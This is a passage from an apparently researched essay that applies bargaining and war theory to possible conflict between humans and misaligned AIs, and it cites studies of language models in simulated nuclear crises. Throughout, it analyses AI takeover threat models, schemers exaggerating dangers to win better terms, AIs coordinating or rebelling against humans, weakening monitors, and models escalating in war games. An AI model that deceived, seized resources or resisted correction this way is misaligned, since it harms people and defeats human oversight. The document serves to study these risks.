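An early AI might accept a deal because it is too weak to take over and expects a more capable system to replace it. Redwood Research argued that two misaligned AIs are unlikely to have the same goals if training picks their goals more or less at random from the many compatible with good performance. An early AI would then gain little from a successor's victory. One reader pointed out that an AI unsure of its own values might still expect other misaligned AIs to arrive at similar ones after reflection. An AI that expected this might refuse any deal and leave the takeover to its successors.

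The AI also has to believe that humans will hand over what they promise. Suppose it has a 2% chance of seizing everything and would get nothing if it failed. If it fully trusted the humans, it would accept a promise of slightly more than 2% of the resources. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that they would keep the promise, it would want more than 4%, even though the deal would be worth no more to the humans. A takeover attempt would lose the humans 2% on average, plus whatever damage it did, so they would give up 4% only if avoiding that damage and getting the AI's help were together worth at least another 2%.

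Enforceable property rights or a series of small payments would make the promise more believable. Redwood Research also suggested, more speculatively, that humans should keep their word because breaking promises might deter distant civilizations from cooperating with humanity, even without contact. A reader objected that humanity's conduct is only evidence of how similar civilizations behave, and doubted that keeping promises would make early AIs more willing to trade.

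Humans would have trouble trusting the AI too. Another reader of the Redwood post warned that an early schemer could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms, which might lead humans to stop useful research for no reason. This is the private information problem again, since the AI may know more than humans about what the next system could do. Salib and Goldstein also mention CICERO, a 2022 AI system that played the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later broke.

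### What would limit a war once it started?

Goldstein uses another stag hunt to analyse how destructive a war would become. In a total war, each side tries to incapacitate the other completely. In a limited war, each leaves some targets or weapons alone and may only be trying to get a better settlement. The payoffs are again illustrative, with side A's first:

| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
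|---|---|---|
| A fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| A fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but a side that expects the other to wage total war should wage it too. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to show it.

Enemies may be unable to negotiate such limits while fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they can still coordinate on focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to choose them. For instance, people asked to pick the same positive number without talking to each other tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or a ban on poison gas can be a focal point. It helps if each side can answer a violation in kind, because each then has a reason to spare the other's cities to protect its own.

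Goldstein thinks many of these focal points would be missing in a war with AIs. There may be no AI civilians, because any system might be able to fight. AIs may have no cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Biological weapons would threaten only humans. He suggests creating focal points in advance, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Drawing on a 1955 idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, he also suggests publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of AI computers that humans would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. This proposal implies that AIs would have something valuable to lose. The two sides may therefore have enough in common for some limits to work, though they would have no history of respecting them.

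Goldstein lists missing focal points among the causes of war, but his argument about them concerns how severe a war becomes, not whether it starts. In the bargaining model, expecting a total war makes a settlement easier. If the disputed pot is worth 1, a limited war in his example leaves the two sides with 0.8 between them, and a total war leaves them with 0.2. The bargaining range is therefore 0.2 wide if they expect a limited war and 0.8 wide if they expect a total one. A lack of focal points could still help start a war if it made each side more afraid of being struck first, but that would depend on how much an attacker gained from surprise.

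## What if war would cost the AI almost nothing?

In most of the examples so far, the AI side's losses from war would equal about a tenth of the disputed resources. An AI far more capable than humans might lose much less. Suppose it would win with probability 0.99 and its losses from fighting would equal 0.001 of the resources. It expects 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.011 to humans.

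A settlement still exists. If the humans have a 0.01 chance of winning and war would cost them 0.1, they expect 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 from fighting, so they would rather accept nothing than fight. The AI will concede at most 1 − *p* + *a*, which is the humans' chance of winning plus the AI's own cost of war. If that cost is 0.001, the limit is 0.011, and any human share between 0 and 0.011 is better for both sides than war.

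| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of war | Most the AI will concede |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

In the third row, nearly all of the AI's 0.011 concession comes from its slight doubt about winning. An AI certain of victory would concede only 0.001.

These shares may be too small for humans to live on. If so, the model's assumption that humans value every unit of resources equally is wrong. Suppose humans need 0.05 of the resources for everyone to survive. A share of 0.011 would support about a fifth of them. If a share that small could support nobody, humans would have nothing to lose by fighting and would take their 1% chance of winning. The AI could prevent that war by conceding 0.05, but it would lose less by fighting.

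Goldstein leaves such cases out of his analysis, comparing them to people stepping on ant-hills. Suppose a builder can clear an ant-hill for $50. Even if ants could understand an offer, the builder would pay them at most $50 to leave, however much the nest was worth to them. If arranging the deal cost more than that, the builder would just clear the ant-hill. Similarly, the AI in the example gains at most 0.011 by settling, so it has no reason to negotiate if talking to humans and checking that they kept the deal would use up more than that. Humans can understand an offer, though, so a deal with them would be much easier to arrange than one with ants.

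### How much could humans demand?

One critic of Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted for the sake of argument that a misaligned AI would probably rather negotiate than fight, but argued that humans could demand no more than it would cost the AI to eliminate them. This is the same limit given above for an AI that is certain to win.

The critic compared this limit with what humans need. If everyone lived at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8.2 billion people would still occupy about 6.3 million square kilometres. By the figures in Our World in Data (2024), this is about 6% of habitable land, or a little over 4% of all land, slightly less than the critic's own estimate. Farming currently takes up 48 million square kilometres, or 44% of habitable land. Livestock use over three-quarters of that, so people could get by with much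 less, but the critic thought the reduction would take many years.

The AI might lose far less by eliminating humans than by leaving them this much, for example if it could destroy their food supply. Humans could try to make war worse for the AI by threatening to destroy resources it wanted. The critic doubted that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough against an AI that had spread too widely for anyone to switch it off.

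This argument leaves out the AI's doubt about winning, which could matter a lot if the prize is much larger than the Earth. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, imagines an AI that could almost certainly take over but would rather not risk failure. The AI demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and offers humans the rest. The proposal treats this deal as far better for humans than a fight they would almost surely lose, though the deal would also mean that alignment had already failed catastrophically.

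An AI with that much to gain would compare what it would lose by sparing humans with what it would risk by attacking them. Suppose it thinks a war has a 0.1% chance of leaving it with nothing. It would then leave humans the Earth if doing so reduced its eventual gains by less than 0.1%. The Earth is a negligible part of the universe, but the critic argued that its resources would matter most to the AI at the start, when it was building power plants and spacecraft. Because the universe is expanding, any delay would put some of it permanently out of reach. If keeping farmland and clean air for humans slowed the AI enough to reduce its gains by more than 0.1%, it would do better to attack. The critic did not estimate the size of this loss, and the case for a generous settlement depends heavily on it.

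### When would humans be worse off than before AI?

Bargaining guarantees humans only what they could expect if it failed, which may be much less than they have now. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* compares this fallback, called the disagreement point, with the "no-interaction baseline", which is what each side would have if the other did not exist. For humans, the baseline is their welfare before AI. Suppose their welfare was 100 then and would fall to 40 if bargaining failed. They would accept a deal that gave them 45, even though they would have been much better off if AI had never existed.

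In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, all of which belonged to humans before AI. Mohseni's formula for human welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the humans' share and *s* is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, *x* and *s* are both 1. The AI raises *s*, so humans then need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. If resources become ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them.

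An AI that does not care about humans will leave them resources for only two reasons:

- It may need something that humans supply, such as labour, computer chips or infrastructure. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep without humans. Human cooperation is therefore worth 1 − *θ* to it.
- Humans may be able to damage it if bargaining fails. The model measures this damage, *γ*, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity.

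The AI will accept a human share only if it is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. Humans need a share of 1/*s* to match their former welfare, which is possible only if 1/*s* is below this limit. If the AI still depends on humans, their share must also be large enough to sustain their workers and institutions. The next table assumes that resources are ten times as productive as before, so humans need a share of 0.1.

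| AI's independence | Damage humans can do | Limit on the human share | Can humans match their former welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 92% | 0 | 0.08 | No |
| 92% | 0.05 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 | Yes |

In the last two rows, the AI is fully independent, and everything it leaves to humans is a loss to it. Humans can keep their former welfare only if they can make the AI lose more than a tenth of its output. Mohseni does not count the last row as mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

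In the example at the start of this section, the AI would lose an average of 0.011 by going to war, counting the risk of defeat. To match their former welfare with a share of 0.011, humans would need resources to be about 91 times as productive as before AI.

The AI's capability, meaning how much it can produce from each unit of resources, does not by itself change the fraction that human cooperation adds to its output. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, it produces ten times as much both with humans and without them. But greater capability can make threats less effective. If humans can destroy 20 units of output, they can destroy 20% of what an AI producing 100 units makes, but only 2% of what an AI producing 1,000 makes. Humans who need a tenth of the resources could protect their former welfare from the first AI but not from the second. To protect it from the second, they would need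 resources to have become over 50 times as productive as before AI.

Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that human leverage will shrink as AIs become more capable, because they will depend less on humans and the damage humans can do will become smaller relative to what the AIs produce. But AIs could keep depending on humans if new tasks for humans keep appearing, and the relative damage might not shrink if humans find ways to do more damage as AI output grows.

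### Why might humans get less than the limit?

The two sides may not agree on a deal that leaves both better off than they would be without each other, even when such a deal is possible. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give humans only enough to keep them working, or what they would get from a breakdown if that is more. Suppose that resources are three times as productive as before, a breakdown would halve human welfare, and the AI needs to leave humans 5% of resources to keep them working. That 5% would give humans less than a quarter of their former welfare, so they would do better by refusing, and the AI has to offer them enough to keep half of it. Humans can therefore lose half their former welfare even if the AI depends on them completely.

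In Mohseni's illustration of a transition to more powerful AI, humans become worse off than before when the AI is only about a third independent. Deals that would benefit both sides remain possible until it is two-thirds independent. In a test of 16,384 parameter combinations, a mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

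Competition between AIs for human workers would raise the human share of resources, but no higher than the value of human cooperation. If the AIs could produce 95% as much without humans, none of them would give up more than 5% of the resources for human help. This also limits the argument from comparative advantage, because human work may be worth something to an AI but less than humans need to match their former welfare.

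Humans may also compete with one another. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, each will undercut the others until they get no more than they would if bargaining broke down. A group that alone controls an essential input could do much better. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the chips and their supply chain. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all, they stay better off than before until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal at a much lower level of independence. This gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

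### Could care or growth replace leverage?

If the AI cared enough about humans, they could do well even without leverage. For humans to do better than before AI, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power must give human welfare a weight above *κ*/(*κ* + *s*/*e*), where *κ* is the AI's capability and *e* is about 2.72.

| AI's capability | Productivity of resources in human hands | Weight the AI must give human welfare |
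|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 73% |
| 100 | 10 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 73% |

The exact percentages again depend on the model's units. In the first three rows, the required weight approaches 100% because the AI finds ever more valuable uses for the resources that humans need. This assumes that the AI's goals can never be fully satisfied. If they could be, the AI would eventually have little use for more resources, and the required weight would be lower.

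The last row illustrates the optimistic reply that a small share of a vast economy may be enough for humans to live very well. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight stays at 73%. Mohseni accepts that growth lowers the share of resources needed to satisfy humans, but points out that an AI with no concern for them still has no reason to give up even a small share. There may also be a limit to how far growth can reduce the land, food and energy that people need.

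The reply is stronger when humans have some leverage or the AI cares about them a little. A 1.1% share of the resources would be a disaster if people needed 10%, but ample if they needed only 0.1%. The danger is greatest early on, when an AI might already be hard to defeat but its technology could not yet meet human needs with a small share of the resources.

Caring AIs would also have to survive competition from AIs that do not care. Mohseni models this by assuming that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If caring AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans, uncaring ones have an advantage unless penalties take at least 10% of theirs on average. Monitors who catch half of the uncaring AIs must therefore take at least 20% of the resources of each one they catch.

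If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they may become less reliable as uncaring AIs spread. With a 40% penalty and monitors that catch half of the uncaring AIs at first, the penalties work only while uncaring AIs make up less than half of the population. Beyond that point, uncaring AIs take over. Human developers could prevent this by retiring uncaring AIs, but only while they can still identify them and switch them off.

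### Could humans lose everything peacefully?

Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. If they don't threaten it and have nothing it wants, attacking them would waste effort. Mohseni agrees that if such an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans, humans would be no worse off than before if bargaining failed.

But an AI that wants resources can hurt humans just by buying the resources humans need. *Conversation with Noah Smith* describes how this could happen through ordinary competition, with companies turning farmland into solar farms, using building materials for robots instead of housing, and sending electricity to construction sites instead of homes. Smith, an economics writer, thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human jobs. But he acknowledges that if companies can turn energy into more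 computing, starving humans to make more AI might be profitable.

After tractors and motor vehicles similarly replaced horses and mules in the United States, the number of these animals fell by more than half. Mohseni uses this example to answer the objection that very unequal partnerships often last in nature, as with mitochondria, which still live inside the cells that depend on them. But one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the essential work mitochondria do.

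Unlike horses, humans can own property. People with land or shares in AI companies might become rich as prices rose, while those with only their labour to sell would face more expensive food and falling wages. Whether humans starve or prosper could therefore depend on who owns resources when the transition begins and whether AIs continue to respect that ownership.

Humans could lose power without becoming poor. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses "peaceful human disempowerment" to mean a future in which humans lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but coexist with AIs without violence. This definition excludes a future in which AIs heat the atmosphere until everyone dies. Mass starvation caused by high prices would hardly count as coexistence either, even if nobody used force or broke a law.

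Humans may also value the ability to correct an AI, and losing it would leave them worse off even if they had plenty to consume. Mohseni shows that a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power would then have to care about humans to some extent, even if its goals were limited. The more effective the humans' control, the more the AI would have to care about them to accept that control.

### Would other AIs protect human property?

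*Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that AIs need their own reasons to support the legal system, because once they outcompete humans economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on existing laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Shares are worth something only if the company still recognizes its shareholders, and a government can pay people an income by taxing AIs only if the AIs comply.

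Fear of other AIs might give an AI a reason not to seize human property. *The case for AI property rights* argues that violent seizure is unattractive even when it is easy, because every owner fears being next if it becomes normal. An AI might also want to protect the property of less capable owners because newer systems could soon make that AI obsolete too. According to a comment on the paper that Leong shared, by the time small groups could build very capable AIs, the world would probably already contain many others with a stake in preventing a takeover, though humans might have lost power by then.

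In Mohseni's model, this kind of protection adds to *γ*, what the AI loses in a breakdown. If other AIs would take 15% of an attacker's output, humans who need a tenth of the resources could keep their former welfare even without weapons. The threat might also remain effective as technology improved, because the AIs enforcing the law would become more capable along with the AIs they policed. Threats that only humans can carry out lack this advantage.

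However, AIs could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's. The winners of wars have often taken the losers' property while continuing to respect property rights among themselves. AIs might similarly agree to take humans' property and divide it, if each was confident that it would not be next. This would be harder after a gradual transition in which humans and AIs owned and ran companies together, because there would be no obvious way to separate the property to take from the property to protect.

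Mohseni argues that once humans have no leverage, laws that protect them depend on either the values of the AI enforcing those laws or a constraint built into it. This seems too strong, because an AI could enforce the law purely to protect itself. But it would then protect humans only while it thought that an attack on them endangered its own property.

If legal protection failed, extreme inequality could still make war less likely. Humans with almost no chance of winning would accept very bad terms, unless they badly overestimated their strength or the terms left them unable to survive. An AI that could kill everyone quickly would also not need to fight a war, which here means sustained violent conflict. So war could be unlikely even if humans ended up poor or extinct.

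## What if the parties are not unified, rational or willing to divide the stakes?

Humans and AIs could still fight even if they agreed about who would win a war and trusted each other to keep a deal. A leader might profit from a war that ruins everyone else. Both sides might commit to demands that add up to more than there is to divide. Or one side might want the other to suffer.

Clifton makes two claims that cover most of these cases. First, even highly intelligent AIs may end up in conflicts that they find costly. Second, a conflict may be costly to humans but not to the AIs, which would then have no reason of their own to avoid it.

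### Leaders who gain while others pay

Suppose that A has an even chance of winning a war that would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. A as a whole expects 0.4 from fighting, and B will concede up to 0.65, so they should settle. But A's leader decides whether to fight, and personally bears only 2% of A's losses.

That alone does not cause a war. If the leader keeps a tenth of whatever A ends up with, fighting is worth 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048 to the leader, so the leader will accept any deal that gives A at least 0.48. This shrinks the bargaining range from 0.25 to 0.17 but does not eliminate it.

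The danger is greater if the leader gains more from victory than from a treaty, for example because victory brings emergency powers. Suppose the leader would keep 20% of what A wins by fighting but only 10% of what it gets by negotiating. Fighting is then worth 0.098 to the leader, who will reject any deal that gives A less than 0.98. B would rather fight than concede that much.

B could pay the leader directly. If B concedes 0.6 to A, the leader gets 0.06, and a private payment of 0.04 raises this to 0.1, slightly more than the leader expects from war. B keeps 0.36, slightly more than the 0.35 it expects from fighting. A greedy leader can therefore increase what B must give up for peace without making peace impossible. The bribe fails if the leader wants something B cannot supply, such as glory, or could take the money and attack anyway.

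Goldstein leaves this cause of war out of his analysis. He argues that it has less to do with the side under attack, and that we can say little about the motives of future leaders. It could still matter on the human side, as with the AI company that profits from a shutdown while the public bears the risk. It may matter less on the AI side, because identical copies with a shared goal have no leader who profits at the others' expense.

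### Would all the AIs fight on one side?

When Barnett accepted in April 2024 that a war between AIs and humans was plausible, he added that it probably would not split neatly between humans and AIs. Elsewhere in the thread under Leong's post, he argued that the power needed to take over the world rises with the level of technology. Just as inventing a gun does not make someone very powerful if other people can have guns too, he reasoned, a very clever AI has no overwhelming advantage in a world full of them. Dung found this only partly reassuring, because either every new AI would have to be safe or the existing ones would have to be able to stop any that weren't, which depends on whether defence is easier than attack.

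Goldstein thinks AIs could learn to act together in stages. They might begin with strikes against companies that employ AI workers, then pool resources for shared goals, such as research to make AIs more capable. They could next adopt voting rules for common decisions and set up police forces to protect AIs from hostile humans and from each other. Once these forces could resist a small state, the forces could also collect taxes. Digital technology would help, since AIs could vote online, pool money in cryptocurrencies and use cyberattacks to punish AIs that refused to cooperate.

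The second stage is a familiar obstacle for human groups. Each AI would benefit from the research even if it contributed nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Taxes solve this problem, but only once the AIs have an authority strong enough to collect them. Copies of one system might avoid the problem if they all had the same goal. Humans would also notice AIs going on strike and raising a police force, which would give humans time to negotiate, or a reason to attack before the AIs grew stronger.

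A war would not require an AI state, however. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war casualties. If countries took in AIs but gave them fewer rights than humans, AIs and humans could resemble ethnic groups within one state, and AIs that humans kept as slaves would have a powerful incentive to rebel. Even poorly coordinated AIs might be able to fight a guerrilla war. Goldstein is especially concerned about states with weak political institutions, which are more prone to civil war. If AIs won in one of these states, they could create an AI state, which might later fight other states.

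AIs would need less coordination in the civil-war case, but that case also gives some support to Barnett, because AIs that live among humans and have different owners could easily end up on different sides. Such divisions do little to rule out smaller wars, though, and a settlement has to satisfy every additional group that can fight.

### Prizes that the sides cannot split

Clifton uses the example of two countries that both want a holy site. Suppose each values the site at 1, has an even chance of winning it by force, and would lose 0.1 in the fighting. Each then expects 0.4 from war. If A takes the site and gives B money or land worth between 0.4 and 0.6, both do better than they would by fighting.

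Such a side payment works only if A owns enough besides the site and B is willing to accept something else in exchange. B must also stand to lose the payment if it attacks later. Otherwise B could take the 0.4 and then fight for the site. A could reduce this risk by paying in yearly instalments.

If A has nothing to offer, the two sides could draw lots, but Powell pointed out that the loser might refuse to accept the result. Clifton counts an indivisible prize as a separate cause of war only when the sides have no way to randomize. If they can draw lots, bind themselves to the result and have no secrets from each other, there is always a peaceful outcome that both prefer to fighting.

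Humans might find it outrageous to draw lots for control of their army or their laws, although a war over the same prize is also a gamble, with similar odds and many deaths. Enforcement is the more serious obstacle, because humans who lost the draw would have to give up what might protect them from further demands.

AIs may have a better way to enforce such agreements among themselves. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This could also make some indivisible prizes divisible. If two AIs both want sole control of a computer network, they could hand it to a successor that gives weight to each of their goals, and bargain over the weights. Humans could safely join such an arrangement only if they could check the successor's actual goals.

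Most of what humans and AIs might fight over, such as land, energy and computer chips, is easy to divide. Control, such as control of an AI's off-switch, is harder to divide, but mainly because of the commitment problems already described.

### Demands that both sides have locked in

Two sides can also go to war because each has made a demand it can no longer withdraw. Suppose A and B can each either stay flexible or irrevocably demand at least 0.7 of the pot. If both stay flexible, they split the pot evenly. If only one makes the demand, the other gives way and takes 0.3. If both make it, they fight, and each ends up with 0.1.

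| | B binds itself | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A binds itself | A 0.1, B 0.1 | A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| A stays flexible | A 0.3, B 0.7 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. With these payoffs, a side does better to bind itself if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do so. Suppose each side puts that probability at 30%. Each then expects 0.52 from binding itself and 0.44 from staying flexible, so both bind themselves and go to war, even though each reasoned correctly from its mistaken estimate of the other.

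They could avoid this if one side bound itself first and the other saw it do so, since the second side would do better with 0.3 than with 0.1. But the advantage of going first gives each side a reason to move early, before it learns what the other is planning. If both hurry, they may lock in their demands at about the same time.

This is a clear case of Clifton's first claim. In a preventive war, the two sides fight because they cannot bind themselves, but here their ability to bind themselves causes the fighting. AIs that could make very credible promises could make equally credible demands, so the technology that solves the first problem could make the second worse. Sharing private information would not remove the danger either, because each side may still have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to.

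Clifton's main remedy is to make the demands conditional. Each side could add a condition that if the two demands clash, they will try a second way of bargaining, and perhaps a third, before they fight. If the fallback in the example were an even split, both sides would demand 0.7 and each would get 0.5. But they would have to agree on the fallback in advance, and a side that was confident of binding itself first would rather have 0.7.

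Another proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds on a computer, as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. An enemy could then get the same concessions by threatening the harmless act, and if the threat failed, carrying it out would harm nobody.

In a conflict with humans, an AI might bind itself by rewriting its own code, but humans who could not read the code might think it was bluffing and refuse to give way. Governments usually bind themselves through laws and public promises, which a later government can reverse. This makes human commitments less credible, but it also lets humans back down from a mistake more easily.

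### What if an AI wants the other side to suffer?

Clifton's second claim is that even moderately spiteful preferences could make war more likely by narrowing the bargaining range. A purely spiteful agent would try to make its opponent as badly off as possible, however much it harmed itself, but Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely.

We can work out by how much. Let *s* be the weight that A gives to B's losses, so that with *s* = 0.5, taking two units from B is worth as much to A as gaining one unit. A then compares *x* − *s*(1 − *x*) from a deal with (*p* − *a*) − *s*(1 − *p* − *b*) from war. B still accepts any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. The width of the bargaining range falls from *a* + *b* to (*a* + *b*)/(1 + *s*). If both sides are equally spiteful, it falls to (*a* + *b*)(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*). With costs of 0.1 and 0.15, this gives:

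| Weight on the other side's losses | Range if only A is spiteful | Range if both are spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

Spite on one side does not eliminate the bargaining range in this example, because a deal that leaves B with only what it expects from fighting hurts B as much as a war would and spares A its own losses. But a narrower range makes it easier for other problems to prevent a deal. If the two sides together overestimated their chances of winning by 0.2, they could still settle when the range was 0.25 wide, but not when it was 0.17 wide.

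The result changes if war would cost B more than B expects to win by fighting. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning, and war would cost it 0.1 and humans (B) 0.5. Humans expect 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45 from fighting, so they would hand over everything to avoid it. The AI would then get 1, compared with 0.85 from war. But no deal over resources can hurt humans as much as the war would. If the AI values human losses more than a third as much as its own gains, it will choose war. This exception matters because a war could cost humans their lives as well as their property.

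Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as if they had committed to incompatible demands. War is more attractive to a party that likes risk, unless the two sides can hold a lottery instead, as Powell suggested.

An AI might acquire preferences like these in training. If developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, a system can get ahead by harming the others, even if it does somewhat worse itself. An AI that learns from human behaviour might also pick up human biases that lead to conflict. These are reasons to look for spite in AI systems, but not evidence that it is common. Developers can change a training method that rewards spite, so they have some influence over this cause of war before any conflict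 begins.

### How do language models behave in simulated crises?

Experiments with existing AI systems offer some evidence of how they handle conflict, although the models have nothing real to lose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three language models in games where two players led fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population centres.

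| Model | Games in which it reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This figure is better read as an upper limit, because it counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher actions are threats against cities, not attacks. Claude chose one of these threats in a game against itself and explained that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios.

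Unintended escalation occurred in 86% of the games, but Payne had built it into the rules. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. At 10% per action, nineteen such actions would give an 86% chance of at least one accident. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the program had escalated a lesser choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game.

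None of the models ever chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when losing, a finding that bears more directly on bargaining. The mildest action they took was a return to the positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

However, the rules gave the models little reason to compromise. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but did not make the prize smaller, so a central assumption of the bargaining model was missing. The models could withdraw or propose a ceasefire, but they could not agree on a binding division of the territory. Some instructions also pushed them towards war. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that the side with more territory after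 15 turns would take everything. A model that never conceded may simply have been trying to win the game.

The same model also behaved very differently depending on the situation. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only reason. He also warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all the findings and that newer models may behave differently. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the study was more careful about its limitations than most of the headlines about it.

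Other simulations have produced less escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first game, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, who had expected escalation based on earlier studies.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of responses to 151 situations, 76 of them about escalation. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers on escalation were nuclear threats or attacks. Payne's much higher figure of 95% is a share of whole games, not of single answers. A model with an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option each turn, independently of earlier turns, would choose one at least once in 74% of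 games lasting 16 turns, which is about the average length of Payne's games.

Jensen and colleagues also put every question to each model five times, changing the order of the possible answers. All five answers were the same for only 43% of the questions about escalation. The bargaining model assumes that each side has stable preferences that the other can at least estimate. An opponent that may threaten nuclear war once and hold back the next time, in the same situation, is harder to bargain with. Testing it once would reveal little about what it will do.

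### Do models settle when they can?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game, with payoffs ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every player chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Four models played 80 games under each of four sets of rules:

| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
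| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know that there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

In the first version, nearly all the attacks came in the opening round, before the other side had done anything to react to. When the models knew the number of rounds, every game ended in an attack, as the argument about trade with a fixed end predicts, but after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds rather than immediately.

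The three-player result matters if AIs are divided. Part of the increase in attacks comes from adding another potential attacker. If two players who decide independently produce an attack in 65% of games, three should produce one in about 79%. With three players, the models' private explanations also put more emphasis on their own vulnerability and on striking before someone else did. Peace might therefore be harder to keep with several AI factions, even if none could defeat humanity alone.

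The messages were not binding, so a player could promise peace and then attack. The messages still reduced the share of games with an attack by about a third. The models used them to reassure each other and suggest informal rules. This is modest evidence that AI systems can organize cooperation without an authority to enforce it. The same ability could help AIs keep the peace with humans or act together against them.

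None of these experiments included human players, so they cannot show whether the models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. It asked 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate similar teams in separate games. The models matched the experts in how often they chose about half of the 21 possible actions. They were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first of the two rounds, but there was no clear pattern in the second. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions. The study is evidence that AI and human decisions can differ, but both models are now old, so it is weaker evidence of how current systems would compare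 with people.

The results differ again when the players have something to trade. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that bargained by calculating probabilities in the same trading game. The language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. People made concessions out of a sense of fairness. The programs sought the largest gain and often rejected offers. Of the three, the programs come closest to the consequentialist agents Dai had in mind, but they lost only a trade when they refused an offer, whereas refusing a settlement in Dai's example would mean war.

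## How rare is war when both sides could settle?

Experiments with language models cover a few hundred invented crises. The record of human disputes is much larger, and most of them ended without a war. Barnett relies mainly on this record to argue against calling war the default.

### Barnett's case for compromise

Barnett starts with the everyday example of a restaurant selling a meal to a stranger. They trade because both gain, and neither has to share the other's values. He thinks most dealings between people, companies and countries work the same way. If "misaligned" describes anyone who serves your ends only to serve their own, people are routinely misaligned with each other, yet most of the world is at peace.

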